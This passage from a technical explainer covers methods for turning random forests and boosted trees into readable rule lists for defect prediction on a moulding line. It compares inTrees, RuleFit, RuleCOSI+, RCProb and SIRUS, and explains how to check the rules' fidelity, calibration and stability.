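1. If melt temperature is at most 245 °C, then good.
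2. If melt temperature is above 245 °C and packing time is at most 2.5 s, then defect.
3. Otherwise, good.

This rule list matches the majority vote exactly. An engineer can use such a list like a troubleshooting checklist, reading down until a rule applies. Each rule assumes that none of the rules above it applied, so a rule from the middle of a longer list should not be copied on its own onto a notice by the machine.

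inTrees has two weaknesses in quality control. One is the minimum frequency. Deng suggests discarding rules that cover less than, for example, 1% of the data, to avoid overfitting. In Hong and colleagues' table, only 0.9% of the parts failed. A perfect rule that covered every defective part and no good one would fall below the cut. The majority outcome makes matters worse. If 40% of the parts that meet some conditions are defective, inTrees labels them "good", although they fail about forty-five times as often as parts in general. An analyst with rare failures needs a much lower cut and probably a different way of assigning outcomes.

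The other weakness is that inTrees measures error against the inspection results. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that the rule list is therefore not guaranteed to reproduce the forest's predictions. An analyst who wants to describe the forest can replace the inspection results in the outcome column with the forest's predictions.

inTrees still did well in their comparison of 12 methods. On 39 real classification data sets it had the best average rank both for agreement with the forest and for predicting the true outcome. Small trees fitted to the forest's answers came next for agreement, and one type of them agreed best with the forest on the 13 largest sets. Anyone planning to install inTrees should know that CRAN, the main archive for packages in the programming language R, removed it on 12 January 2026 after problems in its automatic checks went unresolved. Mairhöfer and colleagues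 had to fetch it from the archive's old versions and adapt code from its issue tracker to read their forests.

### RuleFit: a weighted sum of rules

RuleFit, the method of Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, replaces the vote with an equation. It makes a rule from every node of every tree except the top one, so it includes partial paths as well as complete ones. A tree with L leaves yields 2(L − 1) rules, and 500 trees with six leaves each yield 5,000. Each rule becomes a variable r that is 1 for parts that meet its conditions and 0 for the others. The prediction is

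prediction = a₀ + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x terms are the original process variables. They are there because rules can only approximate a straight line with a long staircase of steps, and a single linear term can replace all of those.

RuleFit chooses the coefficients to minimise the prediction error plus λ times the sum of their absolute values. This penalty, the lasso, makes most coefficients exactly zero, and the analyst chooses its strength λ by testing on parts outside the training set. Typically about a tenth of the rules keep a nonzero coefficient. On 100 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 rows and 40 variables, Friedman and Popescu's equations were slightly more accurate on average than boosted trees.

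For the ten parts, take the three "defect" rules, leave out the linear terms and the penalty, and fit the equation to the inspector's verdicts. The result is

score = 1/3 × [T above 245] + 2/3 × [T above 245 and t at most 2.5]

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Tree A's rule gets a coefficient of zero, a sensible outcome for a useless tree. But the equation no longer describes the ensemble, in which each tree counts for 1/3. Fitted to the ensemble's scores, the same procedure would give all three rules 1/3 and reproduce every score exactly. So a weighted sum can keep the scores that a rule list loses, provided that the analyst fits it to the ensemble and not to the inspection results.

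The equation also shows why reading its rules one at a time is misleading. The rule for a hot melt and short packing has a coefficient of 2/3, but both parts that meet it have a score of 1 because they also meet the rule for a hot melt. When hundreds of rules remain, a part's score is the sum of dozens of coefficients, some positive and some negative. Friedman and Popescu add that a rule with two variables does not prove that the variables interact, because other rules can cancel the effect.

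To find the rules worth reading, they rank them by importance:

importance = |a| × √(s(1 − s))

where s is the share of training parts that satisfy the rule. In the small equation, the rule for a hot melt has s = 0.5 and an importance of 0.17. The rule with both conditions has s = 0.2 and an importance of 0.27.

The square root also matters for rare failures. It measures how much a rule's column varies, and it is 0.5 for a rule that covers half the parts but only 0.1 for one that covers 1%. The rarer rule therefore needs a coefficient five times as large to have the same overall effect on the predictions, so its penalty is also five times as large. Friedman and Popescu deliberately chose this to keep out rules that rest on a few cases, but on a line with a 1% failure rate, those are the rules the engineer is looking for.

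Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) note in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles via Integer Programming* that RuleFit also tends to do badly with deep trees and highly correlated variables, and factory data contain many correlated temperatures. The R package that Mairhöfer and colleagues used for RuleFit cannot read an existing forest. It grows its own trees, so its rules come from a different ensemble than the one on the production line. RuleFit suits an analyst who needs accurate scores and can work through the sum on a computer, but it is a poor choice for a sheet that an operator has to read.

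### RuleCOSI+: merge the trees, then simplify

A list of merged rules is easier to read because only one rule determines the prediction for each part. *RuleCOSI* (Obregon, Kim and Jung, 2019) tested the merging approach on several data sets, including one from a manufacturing company. *RuleCOSI+* (Obregon and Jung, 2023) extends the approach from boosted trees to random forests and works with hundreds of trees.

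The program starts with the rules of one tree, then adds the other trees one at a time. Obregon describes the cycle in the later *RCProb* paper. The program pairs every rule in the current list with every rule of the next tree and joins their conditions, then discards pairs that cover too few training parts or have too low a precision. It prunes the rest by sequential covering: it sorts the rules, keeps the best one, sets aside the parts that rule covers, recalculates the statistics on the remaining parts and picks again. It then tries to shorten each surviving rule by dropping conditions. The new list replaces the old one if it is better. After the last tree, a default rule handles any part that no other rule covers.

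Dropping conditions needs a fair way to compare a narrow rule that has made no mistakes with a broader one that has made a few. A rule that was right on both of the two parts it covers has an observed error of zero, but nobody would bet on it. RuleCOSI+ therefore uses a pessimistic error estimate, an upper limit for the error that the rule might really have:

pessimistic error = [e + z²/(2N) + z√(e(1 − e)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

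Here N is the number of training parts that satisfy the rule, e is the observed error on them, and z depends on a confidence level that the analyst chooses. At a level of 0.25, z is about 1.15. For a rule with no errors, the formula simplifies to z²/(N + z²), which gives a pessimistic error of 0.40 if the rule covers 2 parts and 0.013 if it covers 100. A rule that covers 100 parts and gets five of them wrong has a pessimistic error of 0.08, much lower than that of the error-free rule on 2 parts. Lower confidence levels are stricter. The error-free rule on 2 parts has a pessimistic error of 0.58 at a level of 0.10 and 0.26 at 0.40.

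The program drops a condition when doing so lowers the estimate. Suppose that merging trees A and B has produced the rule "if melt temperature is at most 245 °C and packing time is above 2.0 s, then good". This rule covers parts 4 and 10 without error, and its estimate is 0.40. Without the packing condition, it covers five parts, still without error, and the estimate falls to 0.21, so the program drops the condition. The rule "if melt temperature is above 245 °C and packing time is at most 2.5 s, then defect" also has an estimate of 0.40. Removing the packing condition raises the estimate to 0.65, because two of the five parts the rule then covers are good. Removing the temperature condition instead raises it to 0.84, because four of the six parts covered are good. The program therefore keeps both conditions.

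Merging can also leave a meaningless limit in a rule. Tree A contributes the condition "packing time above 2.0 s", so one merged rule predicts a defect when the melt is above 245 °C and packing time is between 2.0 and 2.5 s. The matching rule for hot parts with 2.0 s or less covers no training parts, so it drops out. Without the lower limit of 2.0 s, the surviving rule would cover the same two parts and its estimate would stay at 0.40, so a program that drops a condition only when the estimate strictly improves keeps the limit. The default rule then classifies a part moulded at 250 °C with 1.8 s of packing as good, although all three trees vote "defect".

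A moulding engineer would probably notice that a rule with such a gap makes no physical sense. With less familiar variables, the analyst has to look for these gaps. For each limit in a rule, the analyst can count the training parts that lie just beyond it and meet the rule's other conditions. If there are none, the training data provide no evidence for that limit.

Obregon and Jung tested RuleCOSI+ on 33 data sets, using two kinds of ensemble that grow trees independently and four kinds of boosting. Among five simplification methods, RuleCOSI+ and RuleFit had the best F1 scores for random forests and gradient boosting. RuleCOSI+'s rule sets were on average less than half the size of RuleFit's. When the two methods are equally accurate, the smaller rule sets are a strong reason for an engineer who has to read them to choose RuleCOSI+.

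The rule sets also made slightly fewer errors on average than the ensembles they came from, except with CatBoost, the program that did best on Greif and colleagues' moulding data. Fewer errors are useful for prediction, but a rule set that outperforms its ensemble must classify some parts differently. RuleCOSI+, like inTrees, calculates precision from the recorded outcomes, so its rules tend to follow the inspection results when these conflict with the ensemble's predictions.

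### Choosing rules by optimisation

inTrees and RuleCOSI+ are greedy. They settle each step before looking at the next, and an early choice can rule out a better list. Optimisation methods instead state what a good list looks like and leave a solver to search for the best one.

The method in *Generating Explainable Rule Sets from Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods by Answer Set Programming* (Takemura and Inoue, 2021) lets the user write requirements for the rule set as logical statements. These can set a minimum support for each rule, exclude any rule that another outperforms, or cap the number of rules. A process engineer could also use them to allow only rules about variables that an operator can set. None of the other methods offers this so directly.

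Takemura and Inoue select whole rules without recombining conditions, so every rule they return exists in at least one tree. They consider the rules faithful to the model in that sense, but it is a weak sense. Tree A's rule meets it, yet the other two trees outvote tree A on all three parts that satisfy the rule. A rule merged from several trees may describe the vote correctly even if it appears in none of them.

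Bonasera and Carrizosa formulate rule selection as a set partitioning problem, in which each training part must fall under exactly one selected rule. The three rules of tree C in the ten-part example meet this condition. Engineers can read such rules in any order because no two cover the same training part. A new part may still match two rules or none, since the solver only checks the training data. The problem is an integer program, an optimisation over yes-or-no decisions, and the user can change the measure of error without changing the method.

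In the method of Liu and colleagues, the solver also shortens the rules as it selects them. For each node in each tree, it chooses whether a rule ends there, so a path with six conditions can become a rule with only the first two. If a rule ends at one node, no other rule may end further down the same branch. Each chosen rule gets a weight, and the prediction is the weighted sum. The solver minimises the squared prediction error, plus a small penalty on large weights, within a budget K. The budget can count the rules, their conditions or the different variables that each rule uses.

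Integer programs of this size used to be impractical to solve. With 100 trees of depth 3 and 1,000 observations, two leading commercial solvers failed to finish in three hours, while Liu and colleagues' algorithm found the best 20 rules in 1.7 seconds. With 500 trees of depth 4 and 10,000 observations, their algorithm took just under an hour. A faster approximate version handles 500 trees of depth 7 and computes results for 50 different budgets within five minutes, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

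The other guarantee is statistical. If the budget counts conditions, the error of the extracted model exceeds that of the best model within the same budget by at most about

σ² × K × log(e·n·p) / n

up to a constant factor, with high probability. Here e is the base of natural logarithms, n is the number of observations, p the number of variables and σ² the variance of the noise in the measurements. If the budget counts rules, the term is larger by a factor equal to the depth of the trees. For 8,000 parts, 45 variables and a budget of 20 conditions it comes to about 0.035σ². A small rule set from a few thousand parts therefore loses little through the selection itself.

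The "error" in this bound is the distance from the true average response of the process, not from the ensemble's predictions. The bound therefore supports using the rules to model the process, but it doesn't guarantee that they describe the ensemble. It also assumes a numerical outcome with normally distributed noise, so it could apply to part weight or sink mark depth but not to a pass-or-fail verdict.

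On 25 data sets with numerical outcomes, Liu and colleagues extracted 10 to 25 rules from boosted trees. Their R² was about 8% higher than that of the best rival, FIRE, with trees of depth 3, and about 50% higher with trees of depth 7, where the ability to shorten rules matters most. With ten rules, the median loss against the full ensemble was about 10%. They present the rules as a scorecard. In a model of how long patients stay in intensive care, each rule has a number of days next to it, such as +1.86 or −0.85. The reader starts with the average stay and adds the numbers for the rules that apply. A scorecard for part weight in grams would work the same way. With ten rules, an engineer can do the arithmetic on paper and see which condition changes the predicted weight most.

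### How many rules for how much accuracy

Obregon's 2026 benchmark compares several methods on 23 classification data sets. The table gives the averages for random forests. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. RCProb is Obregon's successor to RuleCOSI+, and DefragTrees searches for a few regions that approximate the whole forest.

| Model | Rules | Conditions per rule | Macro-F1 |
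|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | – | – | 0.851 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 35.8 | 3.4 | 0.834 |
| RCProb | 20.0 | 4.4 | 0.828 |
| Single decision tree | 27.8 | 4.5 | 0.828 |
| inTrees | 14.9 | 2.6 | 0.778 |
| DefragTrees | 3.2 | 4.9 | 0.545 |

Here RuleCOSI+ is slightly worse than the forest, whereas in the 2023 tests its rules were slightly better than most of the ensembles. Both results come from RuleCOSI+'s developer, and Mairhöfer and colleagues did not include RuleCOSI+ among the 12 methods they compared, so these studies contain no independent comparison of it with inTrees. Still, the pattern is plausible, with inTrees losing some accuracy but giving less than half as many rules, each of them shorter. An engineer discussing the causes of sink marks in a meeting may well prefer 15 short rules to 36 longer ones.

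The single tree, trained directly on the data, performs practically as well as RuleCOSI+ and takes a hundredth of a second to fit. An analyst should fit one and compare it with the ensemble before extracting rules. Extraction is worthwhile when the ensemble finds clearly more defects than the single tree and the rules keep most of that advantage, or when the factory already runs the ensemble and people need to know why it raises alarms. In the second case, the quickest way to start is to fit a small tree to the ensemble's predictions. RuleCOSI+ is worth trying if that tree needs too many leaves to match them.

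Extraction methods return limits such as 2.487 s, which somebody will round to 2.5 s. Rounding can greatly change which parts a rule covers. If operators often set the packing time to exactly 2.5 s, changing "at most 2.487 s" to "at most 2.5 s" makes the condition include all of those parts. The analyst should round the limits and recount the parts before anyone prints the rules.

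## Checking that the rules match the model

Every extraction method simplifies the ensemble, and rounding the limits changes the rules again. The analyst therefore has to compare the finished rule list with the ensemble by running both on the same parts and counting how often their answers agree.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of parts for which a rule's prediction matches the ensemble's, and accuracy is the share for which it matches the inspection result. In the ten-part example, the rule "if melt temperature is above 245 °C, then defect" has a fidelity of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.8, while the ensemble's accuracy is 0.9.

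Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the rule and the ensemble is right whenever they disagree. They disagree on parts 7, 8 and 9. The rule is right about part 7 and the ensemble about parts 8 and 9, so the rule classifies one fewer part correctly. A rule list with a fidelity of 0.98 can therefore differ from its ensemble in accuracy by at most 0.02. But rules can be as accurate as the ensemble without describing it well, because two models that are each 90% accurate can make their mistakes on different parts and disagree on a fifth of all parts.

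Fidelity is easy to measure because it needs no inspection results. The ensemble can score any part with recorded process values, so the analyst can use last week's production even if nobody inspected it. The parts should be new to both the ensemble and the extraction method, because the method selects rules that fit the training parts.

Obregon measured fidelity this way in the 2026 benchmark, which used 23 data sets of 90 to 17,898 records each. Each method simplified the same trained ensembles, which had 50 to 250 trees. Five-fold cross-validation, repeated three times, gave 15 rounds of testing on unseen cases for each data set and type of ensemble. The table shows the average fidelity.

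| Method | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| RCProb | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| inTrees | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| DefragTrees | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Even RuleCOSI+ gives a different prediction from the forest in about one case in eleven, which is a lot if the forest flags one part in a hundred. Most of the data sets are also much better balanced than production line data. Only three of the 23 have a largest class more than ten times the size of the smallest.

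Rules tend to disagree with the model most often on the cases it gets wrong. *Forest-ORE* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) used optimisation to select rules from random forests and tested them on 36 data sets. The rules agreed with the forest on 95% of the test cases it had classified correctly, but on only 74% of those it had misclassified. Haddouchi and Berrado consider the correct cases more worth imitating, which makes sense if the rules will replace the forest. But if the factory keeps using the forest, engineers will often ask about its false alarms, which the rules explain less reliably than its correct classifications.

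The default rule was weaker still. It received about 5% of the cases and agreed with the forest on 55% of them.

### When almost every part is good

If an ensemble flags 20 of 1,000 parts, a rule list containing only "every part is good" agrees with it on the other 980. The list's fidelity is 98%, although it explains none of the alarms. Hong and colleagues' moulding model flagged 29 of 3,995 test parts, so the same list would have an even higher fidelity of 99.3%.

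Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related problem with neural networks that predict numbers. Linear surrogates could match a network's output closely and still miss the part that made the network better than simpler models. Several surrogates predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

One correction is to compare the rules with a trivial reference. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, does this with a score that, for yes-or-no answers, becomes

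skill = 1 − (share of parts where the rules disagree with the model) / (share where the reference disagrees with it)

A rule list has a skill of 1 if it copies the model perfectly and 0 if it matches the model only as well as the reference does. If the reference predicts that every part is good, it disagrees with the ten-part ensemble on parts 5 and 6. The rule "above 245 °C, then defect" disagrees on three parts, so its skill is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, which means it describes the ensemble less accurately than the reference does.

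Skill still counts all disagreements equally. A list that reproduces all 20 alarms and adds 20 of its own disagrees with the model on 20 parts, as does the list that passes every part. Both have a skill of 0, although an engineer could learn a lot from the first list and nothing from the second. *DeforestVis* (2023), a tool that imitates an ensemble with one-question trees, also uses overall agreement, and lists imbalanced data and errors with unequal costs among its limitations.

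A more informative comparison gives the share of the ensemble's alarms that the rules also raise and the share of the rules' alarms that the ensemble also raises. In the ten-part example, the temperature rule raises both of the ensemble's alarms, but the ensemble raises only two of the rule's five.

Lal, Chen and Mithal (2022), in *TE2Rules*, extracted rules from boosted ensembles of 100 to 500 trees on three data sets about criminal reoffending, bank marketing and income. The rules from inTrees and DefragTrees had very high overall fidelity but did poorly on the cases that the ensembles placed in the rarer class. Most of the inTrees rules described the common class. DefragTrees still did worse on these cases when allowed ten times as many rules as TE2Rules.

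Forsberg and colleagues used their own program on the carpet forest. It generates rules only for the rare class, by looking for combinations of tree branches that often occur together when the ensemble flags a case. It keeps a combination as a rule if the ensemble flags at least 95% of the training cases that satisfy it, then selects from these rules until they cover every flagged training case. The program also has a function that returns the rules' fidelity on flagged cases, on unflagged cases and overall.

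Agreement matters both on the cases the ensemble flags and on those it does not. In the reoffending example, ten rules matched the ensemble on 99.4% of the test cases it flagged and on 91.5% of the rest. That is good when the ensemble flags roughly four cases in ten, as it did there. With the same percentages on the line with 20 alarms in 1,000 parts, the rules would reproduce nearly all the alarms but add about 83 that the ensemble did not raise, which is about four-fifths of the rules' total.

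### One rule at a time

A good list can contain bad rules, so the analyst should also check each rule by counting how often it agrees with the ensemble and how often it agrees with the inspector. Four rules from the ten-part example show why both counts are needed.

| Rule | Parts covered | Ensemble agrees | Inspector agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| T above 245, then defect | 5–9 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
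| T above 245 and t at most 2.5, then defect | 5, 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| t above 2.5, then good | 7–10 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| t at most 2.0, then good | 1–3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The rule for packing times above 2.5 s matches the ensemble's prediction for every part it covers, including the wrong prediction for part 7. An analyst who checked the rule only against the inspection results would attribute the ensemble's error to the rule.

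Rule extraction programs calculate precision differently. TE2Rules uses the ensemble's predictions, while RuleCOSI+ uses the recorded outcomes. A reported precision of 95% can therefore mean that the model flags 95% of the parts a rule covers or that 95% of those parts actually fail.

The analyst should repeat the counts on unseen parts. In the reoffending example, most of the ten rules were nearly as precise on test cases as in training. The broadest covered 58% of the flagged training cases, and its precision fell from 0.973 in training to 0.957 on test cases. But the precision of a rule that covered under 4% of the flagged cases fell from 1.000 to 0.929.

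In an ordered list, a rule's precision should be calculated only from the parts that no earlier rule has matched. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) applies the same idea to readability by counting each rule's own conditions plus those of every rule above it. By that count, RuleCOSI+ was hard to read, although it produced the fewest rules. In Obregon's tests on random forests, a case covered by RuleCOSI+'s rules satisfied 4.3 of them on average, but only the highest in the list decided the prediction. About 28% of the rules matched some test cases but never decided one.

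On the recorded parts, the last rule in the table never disagrees with the ensemble or the inspector. However, the ensemble would flag a part with short packing and a hot melt, which contradicts the rule. No recorded part combines the two, so more production data of the same kind would not expose the error.

To find such errors, the analyst can invent parts just beyond each limit in a rule and run them through the ensemble. The invented values need to be physically possible. Burger varied real census records by adding random noise to five columns, and about 73% of the new records broke a basic constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Noise that preserved the correlations between the columns did no better. On a moulding machine, a process engineer can give the range of each setting and say which combinations the machine can't reach. The results on invented parts should be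 counted separately, because mixing them with the production parts would make the fidelity depend on how many the analyst invented.

### The percentage beside a rule

Most programs print a probability with each rule, usually the rule's precision on the training parts. In the ten-part example, the rule with both conditions covers parts 5 and 6, which both failed, so the program prints 100%.

Two parts cannot support that. If only half of all such parts were defective, both would still fail a quarter of the time. A simple correction, Laplace smoothing, adds one imaginary part of each outcome before dividing:

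(2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.75

For a rule with 100 parts and no errors, the same correction gives 101/102, or 99%. Laplace smoothing pulls the estimate towards 50%, a strange starting point on a line where 1% of parts fail. The *m*-estimate lets the analyst choose the starting point p and its weight m:

(defective parts covered + m × p) / (parts covered + m)

With m = 2, the rule gets 0.65 at the ten parts' defect rate of 0.3 and would get just over 0.50 at a defect rate of 1%.

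RuleCOSI+ doesn't smooth the probabilities it prints. In Obregon's benchmark, 73% of its rules from random forests, excluding default rules, had a stated probability of exactly 1.0. For rules that classified one to nine unseen cases, the stated probability was on average 0.19 higher than the observed precision. Nearly 39% of the rules classified no unseen cases in a test round, so their probabilities could not be checked there.

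*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) draws on psychological research into overconfidence and concludes that analysts will substantially overrate rules with high precision and low support. Printing a rule's precision as "2 of 2" instead of "100%" shows how few cases the rule covers.

If a rule makes no errors on 59 unseen parts that it covers, the analyst can be 95% confident that its true precision is at least 95%. But a rule for a rare defect might cover only one part in 200. The line would then have to make about 11,800 parts to yield 59 that the rule covers, which is nearly three days of continuous production at a 20-second cycle. Somebody would also have to inspect those 59 parts, because this check compares the rule with real defects.

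### Why the best rule looks too good

The precision percentages beside rules are mostly too high, because the programs search for rules with high precision and so tend to pick ones that scored well partly by chance. Small samples alone would make some percentages too high and others too low.

Suppose that a program considers 50 rules, each covering five different training parts, and that 60% of the parts each rule covers fail in the long run. The chance that all five of a rule's training parts failed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so about four of the 50 rules will cover only failed parts by luck. A program that keeps the most precise rules will keep these four and report 100% precision for each.

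In *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It*, Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2006) measured how far a rule's precision can exceed its true rate, using 300 artificial data sets whose true probabilities they had set. They searched each set for the rule with the highest precision. The rules they found had a precision of 100%, but their true rates averaged 68%. The *m*-estimate with m = 50 cut the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities from 0.119 to 0.009. But it lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, so they remained too high for poor rules and became too low for good ones. The rules it selected were no better, with a true rate of 67%.

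Shuffling the outcomes among the cases leaves no rule with any real value, so the best rule a search then finds looks good only by luck. Repeating this many times shows how good a rule found by chance can look. In one worked example, half of 20 cases are positive, and a rule covers ten cases, eight of them positive. A rule chosen in advance would look that good by luck about once in 180 tries, but the best rule from a search would do so about once in 11. Allowing for the search lowers the rule's estimated precision from 0.8 to about 0.7.

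*Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) attributes overfitting to the same practice of trying many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. The remedies it discusses include shuffling, cross-validation and stricter significance tests.

For a factory with plenty of data, recalculating the percentages on parts that were not used to find the rules is simpler. *Rule by Rule* (2024) does this for an insurance company that wants to process bills automatically. It finds the rules on one set of bills and measures their precision on another, because the company would rather have no prediction than a wrong one.

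### How RCProb estimates the probability

RCProb merges the trees and simplifies the result as RuleCOSI+ does, but changes how it estimates probabilities, both during the search and in the final list.

The first is evidence from single conditions. Far more parts satisfy one condition than satisfy a whole rule, so the estimate for each condition is steadier. In the ten-part example, all three defective parts and two of the seven good ones are above 245 °C. With Laplace smoothing, these shares become 4/5 and 3/9. For "packing time at most 2.5 s", they are 3/5 and 5/9. RCProb multiplies the shares together with the smoothed overall proportions, 4/12 defective and 8/12 good:

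- defective: 4/12 × 4/5 × 3/5 = 0.160
- good: 8/12 × 3/9 × 5/9 = 0.123

The probability of a defect is then 0.160 / (0.160 + 0.123), or about 0.56. This method, called naive Bayes, assumes that the conditions are independent among the defective parts and among the good ones. That assumption is doubtful here because packing time and melt temperature rise together, as it would be for many pairs of variables on a real machine.

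RCProb combines this estimate with an *m*-estimate whose starting point comes from the ensemble. For a random forest, it uses the mix of outcomes in the leaf that the rule came from. The support of the rule determines the balance between the two estimates:

weight of the naive Bayes estimate = parts covered / (parts covered + 50)

At 50 parts they count equally, and below that the ensemble's information counts for more.

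The rule that covers only two parts shows where this can fail. Both parts in tree C's leaf are defective, so the starting point from the ensemble is 1, and so is the *m*-estimate. The naive Bayes estimate has a weight of only 2/52, so RCProb would give a final probability of 98%, compared with 75% from Laplace smoothing. Merging this leaf with leaves from the other trees would not help, because RCProb multiplies their shares and the share of good parts would stay at zero.

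RCProb still made better estimates than RuleCOSI+ for rules that covered very few unseen cases. The table shows the average gap between the stated probability and the observed precision for rules from random forests.

| Unseen cases decided by the rule | RuleCOSI+ | RCProb |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 10–29 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 30–99 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 100 or more | 0.005 | 0.002 |

RCProb was slightly worse between 10 and 99 cases, possibly because the naive Bayes estimate gains weight as support grows, even though the plain count is often good enough by then.

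Obregon's main result is a median reduction in log-loss of 72% for random forests and 62% for boosting. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A wrong prediction made with 95% certainty has a log-loss of 3.0. At 100% certainty the log-loss would be infinite, so the software caps it at about 34.5. Excluding default rules, which were not counted, none of RCProb's rules has a probability of exactly 1.0, and avoiding the largest penalties probably accounts for much of the reduction. The Brier score, which squares the error and therefore penalizes extreme mistakes less, hardly changed.

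A factory that can set aside some inspected parts can get most of RCProb's benefit by using RuleCOSI+ with temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor fitted to held-out cases. In Obregon's tests with random forests on six data sets, temperature scaling reduced RuleCOSI+'s average log-loss from 1.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.25 for RCProb without it.

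RCProb gives better-calibrated percentages than RuleCOSI+, but Obregon's tests detected no difference between the two in fidelity (how closely the rules match the ensemble) or macro-F1, and RCProb was no faster. In "maintenance", the data set most like a production line, the common class has 28 or 29 cases for every one in the rare class. RCProb's macro-F1 there was lower than RuleCOSI+'s, at 0.76 against 0.84 with random forests and 0.75 against 0.85 with boosting. Smoothing may be the cause, because it pulls rules that cover few cases of a rare class towards the common class. Anyone considering RCProb for defects should compare the defects each program catches before switching.

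A quality inspector could use the percentages that RCProb attaches to its rules to decide which parts to recheck. In a medical example, RCProb and RuleCOSI+ produced the same rule predicting that a wart treatment would succeed. RuleCOSI+ gave the rule 100% and RCProb gave it 95.6%. The treatment succeeded for six of the seven unseen patients the rule covered. RuleCOSI+ gave 100% to every rule except the default, so its percentages didn't help decide which patients to double-check first. RCProb's percentages ranged from 87.5% to 95.8%. Asking for a second opinion whenever the percentage was below 90% would have flagged one rule, which was right for eight of ten unseen patients.

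### Before accepting a rule list

The analyst should work through these checks after fixing the alarm threshold and rounding the limits, since both change the rules.

1. Run the ensemble and the rules on parts made after the training data ended. If the ensemble flags only a handful, add more production, which needs no inspection.
2. Count how many of the ensemble's alarms the rules reproduce, and how many of the rules' alarms the ensemble also raises. Agree on a minimum for both before looking at the results.
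3. Compare the number of disagreements with that of a list that passes every part. If the rules have more, find out whether they mostly miss alarms or add them.
4. For each rule, count the unseen parts that reach it, and how often the ensemble and the inspector agree with it. Remove or mark any rule that no unseen part reaches.
5. Check the default rule separately, especially if any of the ensemble's alarms end up there.
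6. Test possible but unrecorded parts just beyond each limit. If the ensemble and the rule disagree about them, correct the limit or write the tested range next to the rule.
7. Print the counts from unseen parts beside each rule, and state whether they refer to the ensemble's answers or to real defects.

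## Unstable rules, and simple models used in place of the ensemble

Factories retrain their models on data from new parts, and the extracted rules can change each time. A list that passed every check in March may share few rules with the one extracted in April, even if the manufacturing process has stayed the same.

### How one verdict changes a rule

The tree grown earlier on the ten invented parts splits at 245 °C and then, among the hot parts, at 252.5 °C. Suppose a second inspector rechecks part 7 and passes it, as could easily happen with a shallow dent. On the corrected table, the same algorithm still splits first at 245 °C. But only parts 5 and 6 now count as defective, so the best second split is at a packing time of 2.6 s. Each tree classifies its own table perfectly, and the two trees agree on nine of the ten parts. However, an operator following the old tree would keep the melt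 out of the band between 245 and 252.5 °C, while one following the new tree would pack hot parts for longer.

In larger tables, a proportionally smaller change in the data can be enough to alter the tree. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) cites Breiman's observation that removing only 2–3% of the training data can produce quite a different tree. The greedy search magnifies small differences because two candidate splits often score almost the same, especially when variables rise together, as packing time and melt temperature do here. A few parts can then determine which split is chosen, and that choice changes the groups from which every split further down starts.

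Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, trace the instability to many models that predict about equally well but look very different. A slight change in the data can alter which one scores best. Breiman called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder.

Averaging hundreds of trees makes a forest's predictions more stable, but not the rules extracted from those trees. Bénard and colleagues ran RuleFit and a similar program, Node harvest, several times on the same data and got quite different rule lists, because the trees are grown at random.

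An engineer who receives a new rule list each month can't tell whether the process has drifted or the search has returned another of the near-equal lists. On the etching line that Li and colleagues describe, a new product changed what determined etch depth, and a changed rule list could have been an early warning. But if the list changes every month anyway, nobody will notice when a change reflects the process. Bénard and colleagues add that domain experts see unstable results as a symptom of arbitrary modelling.

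### Counting the rules that return

The Dice–Sorensen index measures how much two rule lists have in common:

similarity = 2 × (number of rules in both lists) / (rules in list 1 + rules in list 2)

It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no rule in common. The old and new trees give these rules:

| Original verdicts | Part 7 passed |
|---|---|
| T at most 245, then good | T at most 245, then good |
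| T above 245 and at most 252.5, then defect | T above 245 and t at most 2.6, then defect |
| T above 252.5, then good | T above 245 and t above 2.6, then good |

Only one rule appears in both, so the index is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33, although the trees make the same prediction for 90% of the parts. An analyst should report both figures, because similar predictions reassure someone who only uses the alarms, but not someone who changes machine settings because of the rules.

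The index counts only exact matches, so "at most 2.58 s" and "at most 2.62 s" are as different as two rules about different variables. An ordinary tree places its limits midway between recorded values, and on continuous measurements two fresh samples almost never produce the same limit, so the index would be zero for nearly any method. The analyst therefore has to move all limits to a common grid before comparing lists. Bénard and colleagues use deciles, the nine values that divide a variable's data into ten equal groups. Bertsimas and Digalakis instead use a distance that gives partial credit. They divide the shift in a limit by twice the variable's range, so with packing times from 1.5 to 3.0 s, a move from 2.58 to 2.62 s adds only about 0.013 to the distance.

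Researchers usually get a single stability figure by fitting the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and averaging the index over all 45 pairs of lists. That figure is optimistic for a factory because any two fits share eight-ninths of their training parts. Comparing the lists from two separate months is a harder test and closer to what the engineer will experience.

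### SIRUS, built from rules that recur

Bénard and colleagues developed SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable RUle Set) between 2019 and 2021, partly at Safran Tech, the research centre of the French aircraft engine maker Safran. They had in mind the casting and forging of engine parts, where process changes have lasting and expensive consequences. SIRUS grows a forest and keeps the rules that many of its trees share, instead of combining the trees' votes.

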